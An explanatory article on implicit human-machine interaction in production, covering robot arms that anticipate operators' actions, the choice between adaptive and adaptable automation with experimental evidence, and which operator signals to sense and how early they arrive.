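# Implicit human-machine interaction in production: machines that predict what operators will do and adapt on their own

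## What changes when a machine acts on inference instead of commands

In implicit human-machine interaction, a machine responds to something a person did for another purpose, without waiting for a command. In a factory, that person is the operator, who works with the machine or supervises it. Sensors detect a reach, a glance or a change of pace. Software estimates what the operator is doing or will do next, and the machine adapts its behaviour. In the more familiar kind of interaction, the operator gives a command by pressing a button or selecting a program, and the machine carries it out.

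An operator at an assembly station screws covers onto pump housings, and a robot arm fetches each housing from a rack. The station could have a button that she presses when she wants the next housing, or a camera that tracks her hands, so that the arm sets off for the next housing when she reaches for the last screw. Both designs deliver the same housings when all goes well, but with the camera the arm moves because software inferred that she will soon need one, not because she asked. That inference can be wrong even if she has made no mistake and no component has failed, for example when she has dropped a screw and is reaching for a replacement.

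### What "implicit" describes

Schmidt (2000), in *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context*, distinguished explicit from implicit interaction, and most later writers start from that distinction. Interaction is explicit when the user tells the computer what she expects it to do, whether by typed command, graphical control, gesture or speech. It is implicit when the system takes as input an action that is "not primarily aimed to interact with a computerized system." The distinction therefore does not depend on how many sensors the system uses. An operator who waves to call a robot arm over is interacting explicitly, even if the system needs a camera and a trained classifier to recognize the wave.

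Schmidt's example was a rubbish bin that scans the bar codes of whatever people throw away and drafts a shopping list from them. The user drops in an empty can as she would with any other bin. The bin relies on perception (the scan) and interpretation (the rule that things thrown away may belong on the next list). Even with a perfect scanner, it would wrongly list a product she threw out because she disliked it.

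Other researchers have used "implicit" in other senses. In *Explicating "Implicit Interaction"*, Serim and Jacucci (2019) compared its uses in human-computer interaction, psychology and pragmatics (the study of meaning in context) and identified five senses, all of which can occur at the assembly station.

| Sense of "implicit" | What it describes | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | An input and one effect of it | She reaches for a screw in order to fit it, and the arm sets off |
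| In the background of attention | An input, or the machine's response | The housing arrives and she hardly looks up |
| Unaware | An input and one effect of it | She does not know that the camera follows her hands |
| Unconscious | Her own mental process | After thousands of cycles she reaches without thinking |
| Implied | An intention and the action that expresses it | She holds out an open palm to mean "next one, please" |

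An action can fit one of these senses but not another. After a week at the station, the operator knows that her reach starts the arm, but she still reaches to get the screw, so she is aware of the effect but does not intend it. The open palm is a request, even if an indirect one, so it belongs with explicit interaction. Schmidt's own emphasis shifted from purpose to awareness. *Interacting with the Ubiquitous Computer* (Schmidt, Kranz and Holleis, 2005) described implicit use as intended use of a tool by someone who is not actually aware of interacting with a computer.

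Serim and Jacucci apply the word "implicit" to the relation between an input and one particular effect, rather than to interfaces or whole interactions. An effect is implicit when its appropriateness does not depend on the user having acted in order to get it. This is the most useful definition for production work, because a single movement often has several effects and an engineer can list them. When the operator reaches for the screw, she intends to pick it up, but her movement also sends the robot arm to the rack, which she did not intend.

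Because one movement produces two results, the operator skips a separate press. But this bundling also makes it harder to get one effect without the other. Serim and Jacucci give the example of read receipts in messaging, which show the sender that the recipient has opened a message. Some people leave messages unopened to avoid sending one. Similarly, an operator who only wants to tidy the screw tray has to consider that her movement may also trigger the arm.

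People also learn what triggers a machine and then do it on purpose. Dix, in *incidental interaction* (2002), described a hotel guest who waves her arms in bed to bring the lights back on. He had also worked on onCue, software that watched the computer's clipboard and suggested things to do with whatever the user had copied. Early versions offered no direct way to ask for suggestions, so enthusiastic users typed a word into an unrelated document and copied it to make onCue react. Later versions had a box to type in. An operator at the station will likewise fake a reach for the screws if that is the only way to call a housing early. The effect is then explicit, although the code has not changed, and a predictor trained on natural reaches is receiving staged ones. For this reason, Serim and Jacucci treat implicitness as an empirical claim about a user in a situation, which the designer can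 expect to hold but has to check.

### Attention and initiative

That definition determines whether an effect is implicit, but it gives little guidance on how much the machine should do unprompted or how much of its activity it should show. *The Design of Implicit Interactions* (Ju and Leifer, 2008) proposes two scales for these questions. Attentional demand is how much attention the system requires of the user, from foreground to background. Initiative is the degree to which the user or the system starts the interaction. The paper calls interactions reactive when the user starts them and proactive when the system does.

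Four versions of the fetch mark the corners:

- The operator picks a housing variant on a panel and confirms each step (reactive, foreground).
- She presses one key, and the controller works out the rack position, grip and path without showing her any of it (reactive, background).
- A lamp flashes and the panel asks whether to bring the next housing (proactive, foreground).
- The arm fetches the housing while she tightens the last screw and sets it down at the edge of her view (proactive, background).

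Ju and Leifer would call the one-key fetch partly implicit because some of its steps are hidden from the operator. Under Serim and Jacucci's stricter definition, it is explicit because the operator pressed the key to get a housing. The stricter definition suits a factory better because it makes clear who asked for the movement, even when the controller hides the steps.

There are degrees between the corners. Ju and Leifer illustrate them with seven ways a computer might get a missing browser plug-in, ranging from the user diagnosing the fault and installing it herself to the browser having installed it before it was needed. In the middle of the range, the browser offers to install the plug-in and waits for the user to agree, which they say is how most plug-ins work. One step further, the browser announces that it is installing the plug-in. Further still, it installs the plug-in without feedback,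 which they consider more presumptuous because the user loses the chance to oversee the installation and perhaps cancel it. The station has the same options (offer, announced fetch, silent fetch), but fetching there moves physical objects that could hit someone.

A designer cannot ensure that a machine stays in the background. Ju and Leifer point out in a manuscript version of the article that people notice what departs from expectation, so a new device meant to be invisible tends to attract attention because it is new. An arm that fetches unasked will probably spend its first weeks in the foreground, and trials that stop after one session would measure only that period.

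### Ideas that often run together

An adaptable system changes its behaviour only when the operator changes it, while an adaptive system starts changes itself. A robot arm is adaptable if the operator sets the handover height on the panel, and adaptive if the controller adjusts the height after registering that she keeps stooping or stretching. Adaptive changes need not be triggered by the operator. An arm that slows down when its gearbox runs hot is adaptive, but no implicit interaction has taken place. Experimenters have compared adaptive with adaptable control directly, so the choice between them can be based on evidence. Serim and Jacucci caution that "adaptive" describes the machine, and that an operator who has learned to provoke the adaptation is controlling it on purpose.

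Reacting to the present also differs from predicting the next action. Ju and Leifer's example of initiative is a waiter who refills a coffee cup, unasked, because he sees that it is empty. If he set out with the pot while the guest was still drinking, he would be acting on a prediction that could be wrong.

In Schmidt's notation for context-aware devices, each rule pairs a situation with an action and a time value, which shows whether the device is reacting or predicting. One rule, for instance, hides a handheld's screen once the user has been in company, and not writing, for three seconds. The value is usually zero, so that the device acts at once, or positive, so that it waits until the situation has proved stable. Schmidt noted that a negative value, which has the machine act on something that has not happened yet, makes sense where the device can predict what comes next, as when someone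 drives into a car park and will soon be walking. A faulty scale under the screw tray can wrongly report "empty", but a forecast that the operator will want another housing can be wrong because she changed her mind.

An operator's state is different from her intention. Fatigue and workload are states, while planning to reach for the torque driver next is an intention. Dix's definition of incidental interaction, his term for much the same phenomenon as implicit interaction, includes both, since it covers actions "performed for some other purpose" as well as unconscious signs such as blink rate or body temperature. Engineers need to distinguish the two because an estimate of tiredness does not predict which tool she will pick up, and a good forecast of her next reach does not reveal whether she needs a break. A system that slows the line for a tired operator and one that fetches her next part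 may share a camera, but very little of the evidence for one carries over to the other.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of implicit interaction started with a simulated factory. In *Application of a model of human decision making for human/computer communication*, Revesman and Greenstein (1983) wrote that if a computer could accurately predict a person's actions, "an implicit line of communication would exist" between them, with no overt message from the person. Serim and Jacucci trace the use of "implicit" in human-computer interaction to that sentence.

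When a person and a computer share responsibility for the same tasks, each has to avoid duplicating the other's work. The person can tell the computer what she is doing, but that gives her another task. *Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (Virginia Polytechnic Institute, 1983) describes a model that predicts her actions instead. A statistical classifier first estimated, for each task, the probability that the person had detected an event. Dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions, then calculated which action she should take next. Volunteers monitored the machines of a sheet metal plant for failures, and the full model correctly predicted nearly 85% of their actions. In a further experiment, the computer worked alongside them, and performance was significantly better when the computer used the model than when it did not. *Application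 of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking for Human-Computer Communication* (Revesman and Greenstein, 1986) attributes the gain to better human performance and reports no decline in the computer's performance.

That result is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from a comparison with a computer that ignored the model. A stronger comparison would have been with an operator who could tell the computer her plans. Greenstein and Revesman (1986) simulated both methods in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*. The value of prediction depended on how well the model predicted and how the computer allocated tasks in response, while the value of telling the computer depended on how long that took. They found that even a model of modest predictive validity could improve performance, which is hopeful for anyone starting with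 an imperfect predictor. However, a false prediction in that setting misallocates work, whereas near a machine's moving arm it can injure someone, so a modest model may be far from good enough there.

The idea next flourished in context-aware computing, the design of devices that adjust to their surroundings. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Context-Aware Computing* recounts that early computers had no need to adapt because they sat in offices or on factory floors where little changed around them. Handheld devices did need to adapt. In a workshop paper, Schmidt presented a notepad for the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, that switched itself on when the user picked it up and enlarged its type when the user walked. Schmidt, Gellersen and Merz (2000) brought the idea back to industry in *Enabling Implicit Human Computer Interaction*, connecting a wearable tag reader to a company's resource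 planning software so that handling a tagged object triggered an entry. Research on human-centred manufacturing later combined this kind of sensing with adaptive automation, in which control over a task passes between operator and machine in response to an event, a measurement or a model.

### What the approach promises

Advocates of implicit interaction make three main claims: commands take less of the operator's attention, she waits less because the machine starts before she gives a command, and the machine adapts to her instead of using one fixed control scheme for everyone. On the third point, *Innovation potential of human-machine interaction*, from acatech, the German academy of engineering, presents learning machines that adapt to individual abilities and needs as a trend already under way.

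Studies of human teams offer some support by analogy. Butchibabu (2016) summarised these studies and reported that teammates who anticipate one another's needs perform better, and that explicit requests are associated with more communication overhead. But a human colleague who is unsure can ask, and most people quickly notice when they have guessed wrong. None of the three claims should count as established for a given station until someone has measured it there. An operator gains nothing if the attention she saves on pressing buttons goes to watching the arm. A press takes a moment, and she knows exactly what it does; Serim and Jacucci note that being able to model a system's behaviour can itself improve performance. *Range*, a paper on the design of an electronic whiteboard, lists the typical problems of implicit interaction as hidden modes, unexpected action and misunderstood intent, all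 of which reduce an operator's control.

Designers also need to decide beforehand how to measure success. Serim and Jacucci would mostly judge a response by whether it proves appropriate in retrospect, as measured by acceptance or performance, because people's prior intentions are often too vague to serve as a standard. They also want designers to establish whose benefit counts, since a fetch that raises output but leaves the operator more hurried is appropriate for someone, but perhaps not for the operator.

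### The working loop

Schmidt listed three building blocks: perceiving the user and the surroundings, making sense of what the sensors deliver, and an application that uses the result. For a machine that moves things near people, the last of these has to be split up, because having a prediction is no reason in itself to act on it. A working system repeats five steps:

1. Sense. The camera follows the operator's hands, and a scale weighs the screw tray.
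2. Predict. Software estimates how likely she is to want another housing, and how soon.
3. Decide. The controller weighs that estimate against the cost of a needless fetch and the cost of making her wait.
4. Act. The arm fetches the housing, offers to, or stays where it is.
5. Let the operator correct. She can stop the arm, send the housing back, or call for one that the system failed to bring.

Schmidt's design procedure starts by checking whether implicit interaction is feasible. For each condition worth sensing, the designer states the accuracy and update rate that would make it useful and looks for a sensor that delivers them at an acceptable cost. If no condition has such a sensor, the design does not use implicit interaction.

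Serim and Jacucci's analysis shows why the fifth step needs an ordinary call button as well as a stop button. An input that reverses a wrong fetch does not help the operator when the arm fails to come, so she must also be able to call it herself. Where predictions are too weak to act on alone, the machine can be designed to require a further deliberate input from her before anything moves.

If the controller learns from corrections, sending a housing back both clears the bench and retrains the predictor. Serim and Jacucci cite interviews with users of a learning thermostat who, once they realised the limits of what it could learn, changed how they set the temperature to prevent unwanted adaptations. An operator may likewise accept an unwanted housing to avoid training the predictor wrongly, and the log will then record the prediction as correct.

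## Deciding whether the machine or the operator starts a change

An engineer can make the pump station adaptable, so that the operator starts each change, or adaptive, so that the controller does. An adaptable station would have a dial for the arm's speed, a key for the handover height and a button for the next housing. In an adaptive station, the controller would make the same changes itself. This choice comes first because an adaptable station may need no sensors pointed at the operator. The engineer can also choose separately for each function, so the arm could fetch housings unasked while the operator still sets its speed.

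### What can change and what can set it off

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, classified such systems by what changes and by what triggers the change. Earlier classifications had concentrated on tasks passing between person and machine. Theirs has four kinds of change:

- Who does which task. The arm starts driving the screws when the operator falls behind.
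- The order and timing of work. The controller brings a rush order forward, or holds back a minor alert until she has finished the cover.
- The interaction. The panel switches from text to a spoken message while her eyes are on the screws, or the arm starts asking before it acts.
- The content. The panel shows the next step instead of the whole assembly plan.

One system can combine several of these. Feigh and her co-authors describe a communications scheduler for soldiers that estimated their workload. When workload was high, the software took over sorting messages, changed their order, and left each soldier to retrieve them when there was time. They add that designers have probably avoided changing the style of interaction during use because it disrupts operators' understanding of how the machine behaves. An arm that asks on some cycles and acts without asking on others will be harder to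 learn than one that always asks.

The triggers fall into five classes.

| Trigger | What the controller goes by | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her request, or a measure of her workload, fatigue, stress or performance | She presses a key, or her pace drops |
| System | The machine's state or mode | The gripper is holding the heavy housing variant |
| Environment | Conditions or events outside operator and machine | A forklift truck enters the aisle |
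| Task | Progress of the job, or a mismatch between expected and observed actions | She starts on the last screw |
| Time and place | A clock or a position | An hour has passed since the last break |

Because the operator's own request counts as a trigger, the scheme also covers adaptable systems. Intention prediction fits best among the task triggers, since it depends on knowing which step the operator has reached. According to Feigh and colleagues, the hard part of using task triggers is identifying her current task without making her report it.

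Designers also have to decide how long a change lasts and what ends it. Researchers have mostly studied what starts an adaptation, although aviation accidents have resulted from autopilots disengaging when the crew did not expect it. If a robot arm slows down because the operator seems tired, something must eventually return it to full speed, and speeding up without warning may be more dangerous than slowing down was.

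### The case for letting the machine start

To change a setting, the operator has to notice that the present one is no longer suitable, work out a better one and then make the change. A better button speeds up only the last step. Feigh and colleagues object to operator-started change because it takes input, time and attention, which the operator may not have when the change would help her most.

Older experiments on scheduling support this. Tulga and Sheridan found in 1980 that people do not plan ahead when they are very busy. Moray and colleagues found in 1991 that, under time constraints, the time people spent working out the best order of tasks reduced the benefit of following it. An operator who is behind on her pumps is therefore in a poor position to decide whether the arm should take over the screws, even if the key is within reach.

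A machine may need to start a change itself when a human command would come too late. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that takes control when another plane is so close that the pilot may react too slowly. Outside emergencies, a controller can also make adjustments that are too small and frequent for an operator to bother making, such as one each time she leans towards a robot arm.

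### The case for leaving it to the operator

The strongest argument for adaptable control is that whoever answers for the result should be able to decide how the work proceeds. Feigh and her co-authors distinguish between who performs a task, who answers for its outcome, and who may change the way it is done. Handing over a task can divide these roles between different parties. If the controller decides the order in which housings arrive while the supervisor holds the operator to her quota, the operator is responsible for a result that she cannot fully control. The human-factors researcher David Woods called this an authority-responsibility double bind.

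A second reason to have the operator start changes is that she then knows when they will come. The machine also cannot misread her, because it makes no inference. She can act on things that no sensor at the station detects, such as a sore wrist, a trainee beside her or a batch of housings with burrs. Operators who keep making these decisions also stay in practice.

Gloria Calhoun's 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, makes the most direct case for letting the operator start changes. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) summarises her argument. Calhoun gives priority to human authority because of concerns about transparency, trust and accountability. She warns that automatic changes that are hard to predict or seem unreasonable can make users less willing to accept a system and weaken their grasp of the situation.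 She also found ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. This imbalance affects how the experiments should be interpreted, because it suggests that researchers have spent years refining adaptive systems and much less time developing good controls for adaptable ones. Calhoun wants research to turn to adaptable automation with efficient interfaces.

Ten years earlier, however, she and her co-writers Kidwell, Ruff and Parasuraman had concluded that a scheme that rebalances workload automatically might be better for overall performance. They credited adaptable control with less complacency, closer monitoring and more confident operators, but noted that it added to the workload. So the two camps largely agree that operator control takes attention. They disagree about whether it is worth the attention, which depends on how often a setting needs changing,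 how much effort each change takes and how often the machine would get it wrong.

Supervising several vehicles, the task in the 2012 paper, can overload a person. Repetitive assembly, by contrast, is often not demanding enough, and it gives workers little say over how they do the job. Berretta and her co-authors therefore suggest that workers on a production line could welcome a few more decisions, even though the same decisions would burden someone in a control room.

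### Experiments on the two kinds of control

Engineers have been comparing the two approaches for forty years. *An Empirical Comparison of Model-Based and Explicit Communication* (Greenstein, Arnaut and Revesman, 1986) compared two ways for a computer to learn which tasks its human partner would take, by predicting them or by being told. Greenstein and Revesman also compared the two methods in simulations that year, and they proposed using simulation to find the right mix for a given job, which is still a cheap first step for a factory. Prediction can save very little time if a foot pedal already lets the operator call for a housing in a fraction of a second.

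The most relevant comparison for robots that anticipate comes from Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), as described by Berretta and colleagues. People worked with a robot that followed instructions and with a semi-autonomous one that had learned from the previous round which action they would expect. They rated the semi-autonomous robot as more helpful but were also more afraid of it. Liu and colleagues (2016) found that people finished faster with an adaptive partner than with a fixed procedure, and liked it better, especially when it predicted their goal instead of reacting. But the alternative to the adaptive partner in that experiment was one that never adjusted, so we can infer little from it about a partner that the user could adjust.

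Other researchers have used brain signals to trigger changes. Prinzel and colleagues (2000) computed an index of engagement from an electroencephalogram, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, and used it to adjust the automation to counteract swings in engagement. According to Feigh and colleagues, performance improved and workload fell on simple tracking tasks. This shows that a measured operator state can work as a trigger. However, holding a cursor on a target in a laboratory is very different from fitting covers in a noisy hall, and methods for reading such signals have needed constant retuning for each individual.

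The choice of trigger can matter as much as the choice between adaptive and adaptable control. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reviews experiments by Sauer, Wastell and colleagues that compared adaptable control with adaptive control under different triggers. Under high stress, people with adaptable control used more active strategies and felt more confident than people with purely adaptive control. When a drop in performance triggered the change, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than with event triggers or adaptable control. Under low stress, no mode had a clear advantage on the main task.

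A likely reason is that a performance trigger fires just after the operator has made a mistake, so the help feels like a reprimand. An operator who fumbles one screw and sees the arm take over the screwdriving may work more anxiously on the next pump. Johnson reports the same ranking across the studies she pooled. Triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by event triggers, and performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. She mentions newer systems that intervene only when they detect both a drop in performance and a sign of high workload, which should at least prevent an intervention after every small mistake.

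The findings on stress and the argument that busy people cannot manage their machines can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Someone with two seconds to spare has no time to weigh up settings, but someone under strain for an hour may do better with some control.

### The gearbox experiment

The experiment by Berretta and colleagues is closer to factory work than any of these, and it includes all three options: a robot with a fixed speed, one that adjusts its own speed and one whose speed the person adjusts. Each participant built a simplified gearbox once by hand and then four times with a robot arm. The arm held each gear while the participant fitted the shaft and bearings, and then the arm placed the assembled part in the housing. At the end, it inserted eight screws, which the participant fastened with nuts from below. Participants in every group pressed a button to confirm each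 completed step, so the sequence of work still relied on explicit input and the groups differed only in how the arm's speed was set.

In the static group (10 people) the arm ran at 65% of its maximum of 500 millimetres per second. In the adaptable group (11 people) it started at 65%, and participants could switch between 30%, 65% and 100% with three buttons on the robot's handheld control unit. In the adaptive group (6 people) a camera tracked the participant's head and hands. Every 200 milliseconds, software calculated the shortest distance *d* between them and the working point of the gripper, and set the speed accordingly:

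- at 0.25 m or closer, the arm stopped;
- between 0.25 m and 0.75 m, its speed was 500 × (*d* − 0.25) / 0.50 millimetres per second;
- beyond 0.75 m, it ran at the full 500 millimetres per second.

At 0.5 m, for example, the rule gives a speed of 250 millimetres per second. The adaptive arm moved faster than the static one whenever the participant's head and hands were more than about 0.58 m away. At close range it ran somewhat slower than the rule implies, because the researchers had to add a safety buffer for body-tracking errors of up to about 0.2 m.

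| Mean over four assemblies | Static | Adaptive | Adaptable | Pairs that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (absorption in the task, one question) | 4.68 | 8.46 | 6.91 | Static and adaptive |
| Perceived task demands | 1.70 | 1.83 | 2.52 | Static and adaptable |
| Cycle time in seconds | 446 | 320 | 381 | All three pairs |

The adaptable group also rated their autonomy significantly higher than the static group did, and the adaptive group rated how well the workplace fitted them significantly higher. Satisfaction with the collaboration hardly varied. Ratings of safety and comfort were lowest with the adaptive arm, though the difference was not significant. Munzer's participants had reacted similarly.

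Most of adaptive control's significant advantages in this table are over the robot with a fixed speed. Among these outcomes, adaptive and adaptable control differed significantly only in cycle time. The adaptive group had six people, so one or two unusual participants could move any of its averages. Its estimated advantage in flow over the static group is 1.73 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 3.18, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

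The exclusions may also have biased the results. Berretta and her co-authors recruited 31 people and excluded four who failed a check on whether they had understood how the robot's speed was controlled. An even split would have produced groups of 10, 10 and 11, so all four may have come from the adaptive group. If so, that group's results describe only people who had noticed that the arm was adapting to them.

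The result on demands is also weaker than it looks. Flow and demands were the two primary outcomes, and splitting the usual 0.05 significance threshold between them leaves 0.025 for each. The overall group difference is below that threshold for flow (p = 0.016) but not for demands (p = 0.033). The extra demands also didn't last. The adaptable group's rating fell from 3.09 in the first assembly to 1.73 in the fourth, when the static group's was 1.4. People changed the speed only 1.07 times on average, and most soon moved it to 100%. Much of the early effort may have gone into finding a speed they liked, which a worker does only once.

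Cycle time is a poor measure here because the experimenters partly set it by limiting the static arm to 65% of full speed while letting the other two reach 100%. If the static group's 446 seconds had all been robot movement, full speed would have cut them to 290, less than the adaptive group needed. The actual saving would be smaller because people's own work takes up part of the cycle. Still, nobody can tell from these data how much of the adaptive group's lead came from adaptation and how much from a faster arm. The researchers themselves call the comparison with the static group somewhat "unfair".

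The adaptive group's one-minute lead over the adaptable group is harder to explain. An arm that slows down near people cannot, through speed alone, beat one that always runs at the same maximum. Some adaptable participants may have stayed at a lower setting or switched late. The log also included stops after someone misplaced a part. Or the six people in the adaptive group may have been quick assemblers.

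The study's main limitation as evidence about implicit interaction in general is that its robot predicted nothing. It reacted to where the participant's head and hands already were, using a rule that anyone could work out within minutes. Berretta and her co-authors point out that participants who understood the rule could steer the arm by moving closer or stepping back, which may explain why their sense of autonomy came near that of the adaptable group. Someone who steps back to speed the arm up is controlling it explicitly. Because the arm made no predictions about the participant's plans, it also could not act on a wrong one. A robot that moved toward a housing nobody wanted would be a much harder test of adaptive control.

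Berretta and her co-authors lean towards adaptive control for structured, undemanding work, while calling for larger studies. Their data support the narrower conclusion that letting a robot regulate its own speed on a repetitive task did no visible harm and may have helped people stay absorbed. Their explanation is plausible, since operators must shift their attention away from the task to judge whether the speed is right. But the adaptable group had three coarse settings on a handheld unit, which is hardly the efficient interface Calhoun has in mind.

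### Why pooling the studies does not settle it

With groups this small, an engineer might look to a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Johnson pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, where positive values mean improvement. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and the handling of failures and critical events by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). Trust rose by about 0.40, with a wider interval.

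These figures do not show whether adaptive or adaptable control works better, because Johnson counts both as adaptive. She includes studies with "system-initiated or user-initiated switching" and always compares them with fixed automation or manual work. If operators did well in an experiment where they switched modes themselves by pressing a key, the result would raise the pooled effect for "adaptive automation". She coded the studies by who had the authority to switch, but does not report a separate effect for each group. The averages do suggest that adjustable automation tends to outperform fixed automation.

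Even that conclusion needs some caution, because Johnson neither lists the 35 studies nor reports how much their results varied. Readers therefore cannot check whether an average of 0.35 combines large gains in some settings with losses in others. The three intervals she reports in full also extend exactly 0.25 to either side of the estimate, which is surprising because different sets of studies measured the outcomes with different instruments.

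Her comparison of settings may be more useful to a factory than the averages. The benefits were greatest in fast, risky work such as aviation and controlling military drones. In simpler tasks, including some manufacturing assistance, well-designed fixed automation performed almost as well, so a station that builds the same pump all year may need neither kind of adjustment.

### Choosing for each function

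The machine can also propose a change and wait for the operator's consent. Johnson favours mixed control of this kind, and Calhoun found hybrids promising, although few experiments have compared them with leaving changes entirely to the machine or the operator. A proposal spares the operator from having to notice that a change is due and leaves the decision with her, but it also interrupts her. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) built models that predicted whether a person was interruptible. The predictions agreed with people's own reports 78% of the time, so even a system that chose when to interrupt would often choose a bad time. On a cycle of a few seconds, answering a prompt can take longer than pressing a call button would have.

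In another mixture, the operator sets limits or triggers at the start of the shift, and the controller then makes changes according to them. She might cap the arm's speed and let the controller vary it below the cap. She then has to attend to the settings only once per shift instead of once per cycle, and Johnson suggests that involving operators in defining the triggers can make them more willing to accept the system. This mixture looks like the best starting point for many production tasks, though it still needs a direct comparison with the alternatives.

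The table below summarizes the arguments and evidence as a rule of thumb. Reversibility should come first, because a change that nobody can undo is a bad candidate for automatic action, however regular the task is. Protective stops are an exception, since the safety system must start those itself. The row on experience has the least evidence and rests mainly on how quickly the demands of adjusting fell in the gearbox experiment. If a change is reversible but a wrong one still does some harm, choosing whether the machine should act or ask requires a calculation using the predictor's actual error rate.

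| | Machine starts | Machine proposes | Operator starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Undoing the change takes seconds and endangers no one | Undoing it costs parts or several minutes | Nobody can undo it, or only at serious cost |
| Task variability | Small, frequent changes that follow a regular pattern | Changes that recur, but whose cause the sensors often misread | Rare changes, or changes that depend on facts no sensor registers |
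| Time pressure | The change must come sooner than she could command it | The work has natural pauses in which she can answer | She has time to notice, decide and act |
| Operator experience | She is new, and a wrong change would be harmless | She knows the work but not yet the machine's options | She is practised enough to adjust the machine with little thought |

At the pump station, the arm can fetch the next housing without being asked, because the operator needs one every cycle and a housing that comes too early can go back to the rack. The handover height changes perhaps once a shift, and the operator can feel when it is wrong, so she should start that change herself. Switching to a different pump variant in the middle of a batch could leave her with a half-finished pump on the bench, so the controller should propose the switch and wait until she has tightened the last screw.

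## Choosing what to sense about the operator

For the arm at the pump station to fetch housings unasked, its controller needs evidence that the operator will soon want one. This could come from a camera pointed at her hands, or from her electric screwdriver if it counts the screws that reach their set torque. The screwdriver is the better source for this job because it is already on the bench, its count doesn't change when she drops a screw and reaches for a replacement, and it records little about her beyond her progress on the pump.

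The rule is to choose the least intrusive signal that supports the intended adaptation. A signal is more intrusive if it reveals more about the operator beyond her work or requires her to wear more equipment. It supports the adaptation if it carries the right information, arrives early enough, and works for people whose data was not used to develop the system. Every signal in a factory sometimes drops out, so the engineer also has to decide what the machine does when that happens.

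### What each signal measures

| Signal | Measures directly | Software has to infer | How early it comes | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and tool logs | Events in the equipment, such as a screw reaching its torque | Which step comes next | Often seconds ahead, if the order of work is fixed | Rework, skipped steps, unlogged handwork |
| Part and bin sensors | The weight of a tray, or something crossing a light beam | What she took and why | During the reach or just after it | A part put back, a tool left on the scale, dirt |
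| Cameras on body and hands | Light and distance at each pixel | Where her joints are and what she is reaching for | Once her hand moves | Occlusion, gloves, glare, changing light |
| Eye tracker | The direction of her eyes | Whether she will handle what she looks at | Often about half a second before the hand | Poor calibration, an arm in the way, idle glances |
| Force sensor | Push, pull and twist at a handle or tool | Where she wants to move it, or how hard the work is | At contact | Vibration, tremor, forces from the workpiece |
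| Heart, breathing, skin and brain sensors | Electrical activity, chest movement, sweat | Workload, stress or fatigue | After seconds or minutes | Movement, heat, loose contacts, differences between people |

Logs also help interpret the other signals. *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines a depth camera with the robot's state and a record of the assembly step. The software counts a nearly motionless hand as hesitation only during an unfinished exchange with the robot. Without the log, it could mistake rest for hesitation.

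A camera provides only an image, so software has to estimate where the operator's hands are. Gloves hide the outlines and skin tones that hand-tracking software may rely on, and light reflecting off a machined housing can leave holes in a depth image. Eye trackers can be blocked or fail to calibrate. In *GAIPAT*, Grand, Pellier and Jambon (2025) recorded 80 students building figures from large toy bricks. Half wore tracking glasses, and the others had a tracker at the edge of the table, where a moving arm could block its view. If calibration failed altogether, the protocol allowed the session to continue without gaze data.

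An operator's push on a robot can be both a command and a source of information about workload. In *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Yang and Deng, 2026), people guided a marker along a path while a robot arm held it with them. In one control mode, the robot ignored pushes below 2.8 newtons, so that tremor and sensor noise would not move it, and responded fully from 3.6 newtons. Pushing a handle to move the arm is explicit interaction. Chen and colleagues also tried to use software to estimate from the same pushes how demanding the work was, which is an implicit use of force.

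Physiological signals need the most interpretation. In *An adaptive human sensor framework for human–robot collaboration*, Buerkle, Matharu and colleagues (2022) list the usual signs of higher mental workload as a rising heart rate, a less variable heartbeat, slower breathing and weaker alpha waves (brain activity at 8 to 12 hertz). They add that each sign can also mean something else. Skin conductance, which rises with sweat, also has a practical drawback, because researchers typically measure it at the fingertips, which assemblers need for their work.

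### Whether the signal comes early enough

People look at things before they handle them. *Rebellion and Obedience* (2019) cites a finding by Land and colleagues that the eyes lead by around 0.6 seconds, and notes that the gap varies between tasks. *GEAR* (2025), which presents a gaze-guided assembly robot, gives a lead of about 600 milliseconds before grasping, and *TAVIS* (2026) gives 400 to 600 milliseconds before the hand movement. These figures are not interchangeable, because the reach itself takes time, so a lead time needs to be quoted with the event it precedes. In task demonstrations recorded on a robot, *Gaze Prompts* (2026) found a median of 1,667 milliseconds between the last sustained look at the next object and the gripper closing on it, but only 933 milliseconds between the look at the destination and the gripper opening there.

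That lead has to cover every delay between the sensor and the machine's movement. For a camera-based system, an illustrative budget might be:

- 50 ms to capture the image;
- 80 ms to process it;
- 70 ms to send the result to the robot controller;
- 300 ms for the actuator to start moving.

The arm starts moving 500 milliseconds after the cue. If the cue comes 400 milliseconds before the operator acts, the arm starts 100 milliseconds after the operator does. A cue 600 milliseconds ahead leaves 100 to spare, but if the operator's gaze must rest on the part for 150 milliseconds before it counts, the arm starts 50 milliseconds late. Halving the software's processing time would save only 40 milliseconds, while the actuator takes up 300.

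A timing budget based on averages looks safer than it is. If the median lead is 600 milliseconds, half of all reaches give less warning than that. The team should measure its own delays and compare a slow response with a short lead, for example the 95th percentile of the delay with the 10th percentile of the lead.

The budget also covers only the start of the movement. If the arm needs four seconds to bring a housing, the cue has to come four and a half seconds ahead, which is earlier than a glance can provide it. The screwdriver can provide a cue early enough, because with six screws per cover at three seconds each, the fourth screw reaches its torque about six seconds before the operator is ready for the next housing. Gaze is better suited to small, quick adjustments, such as moving the arm out of her way, and even those need faster hardware than in this example.

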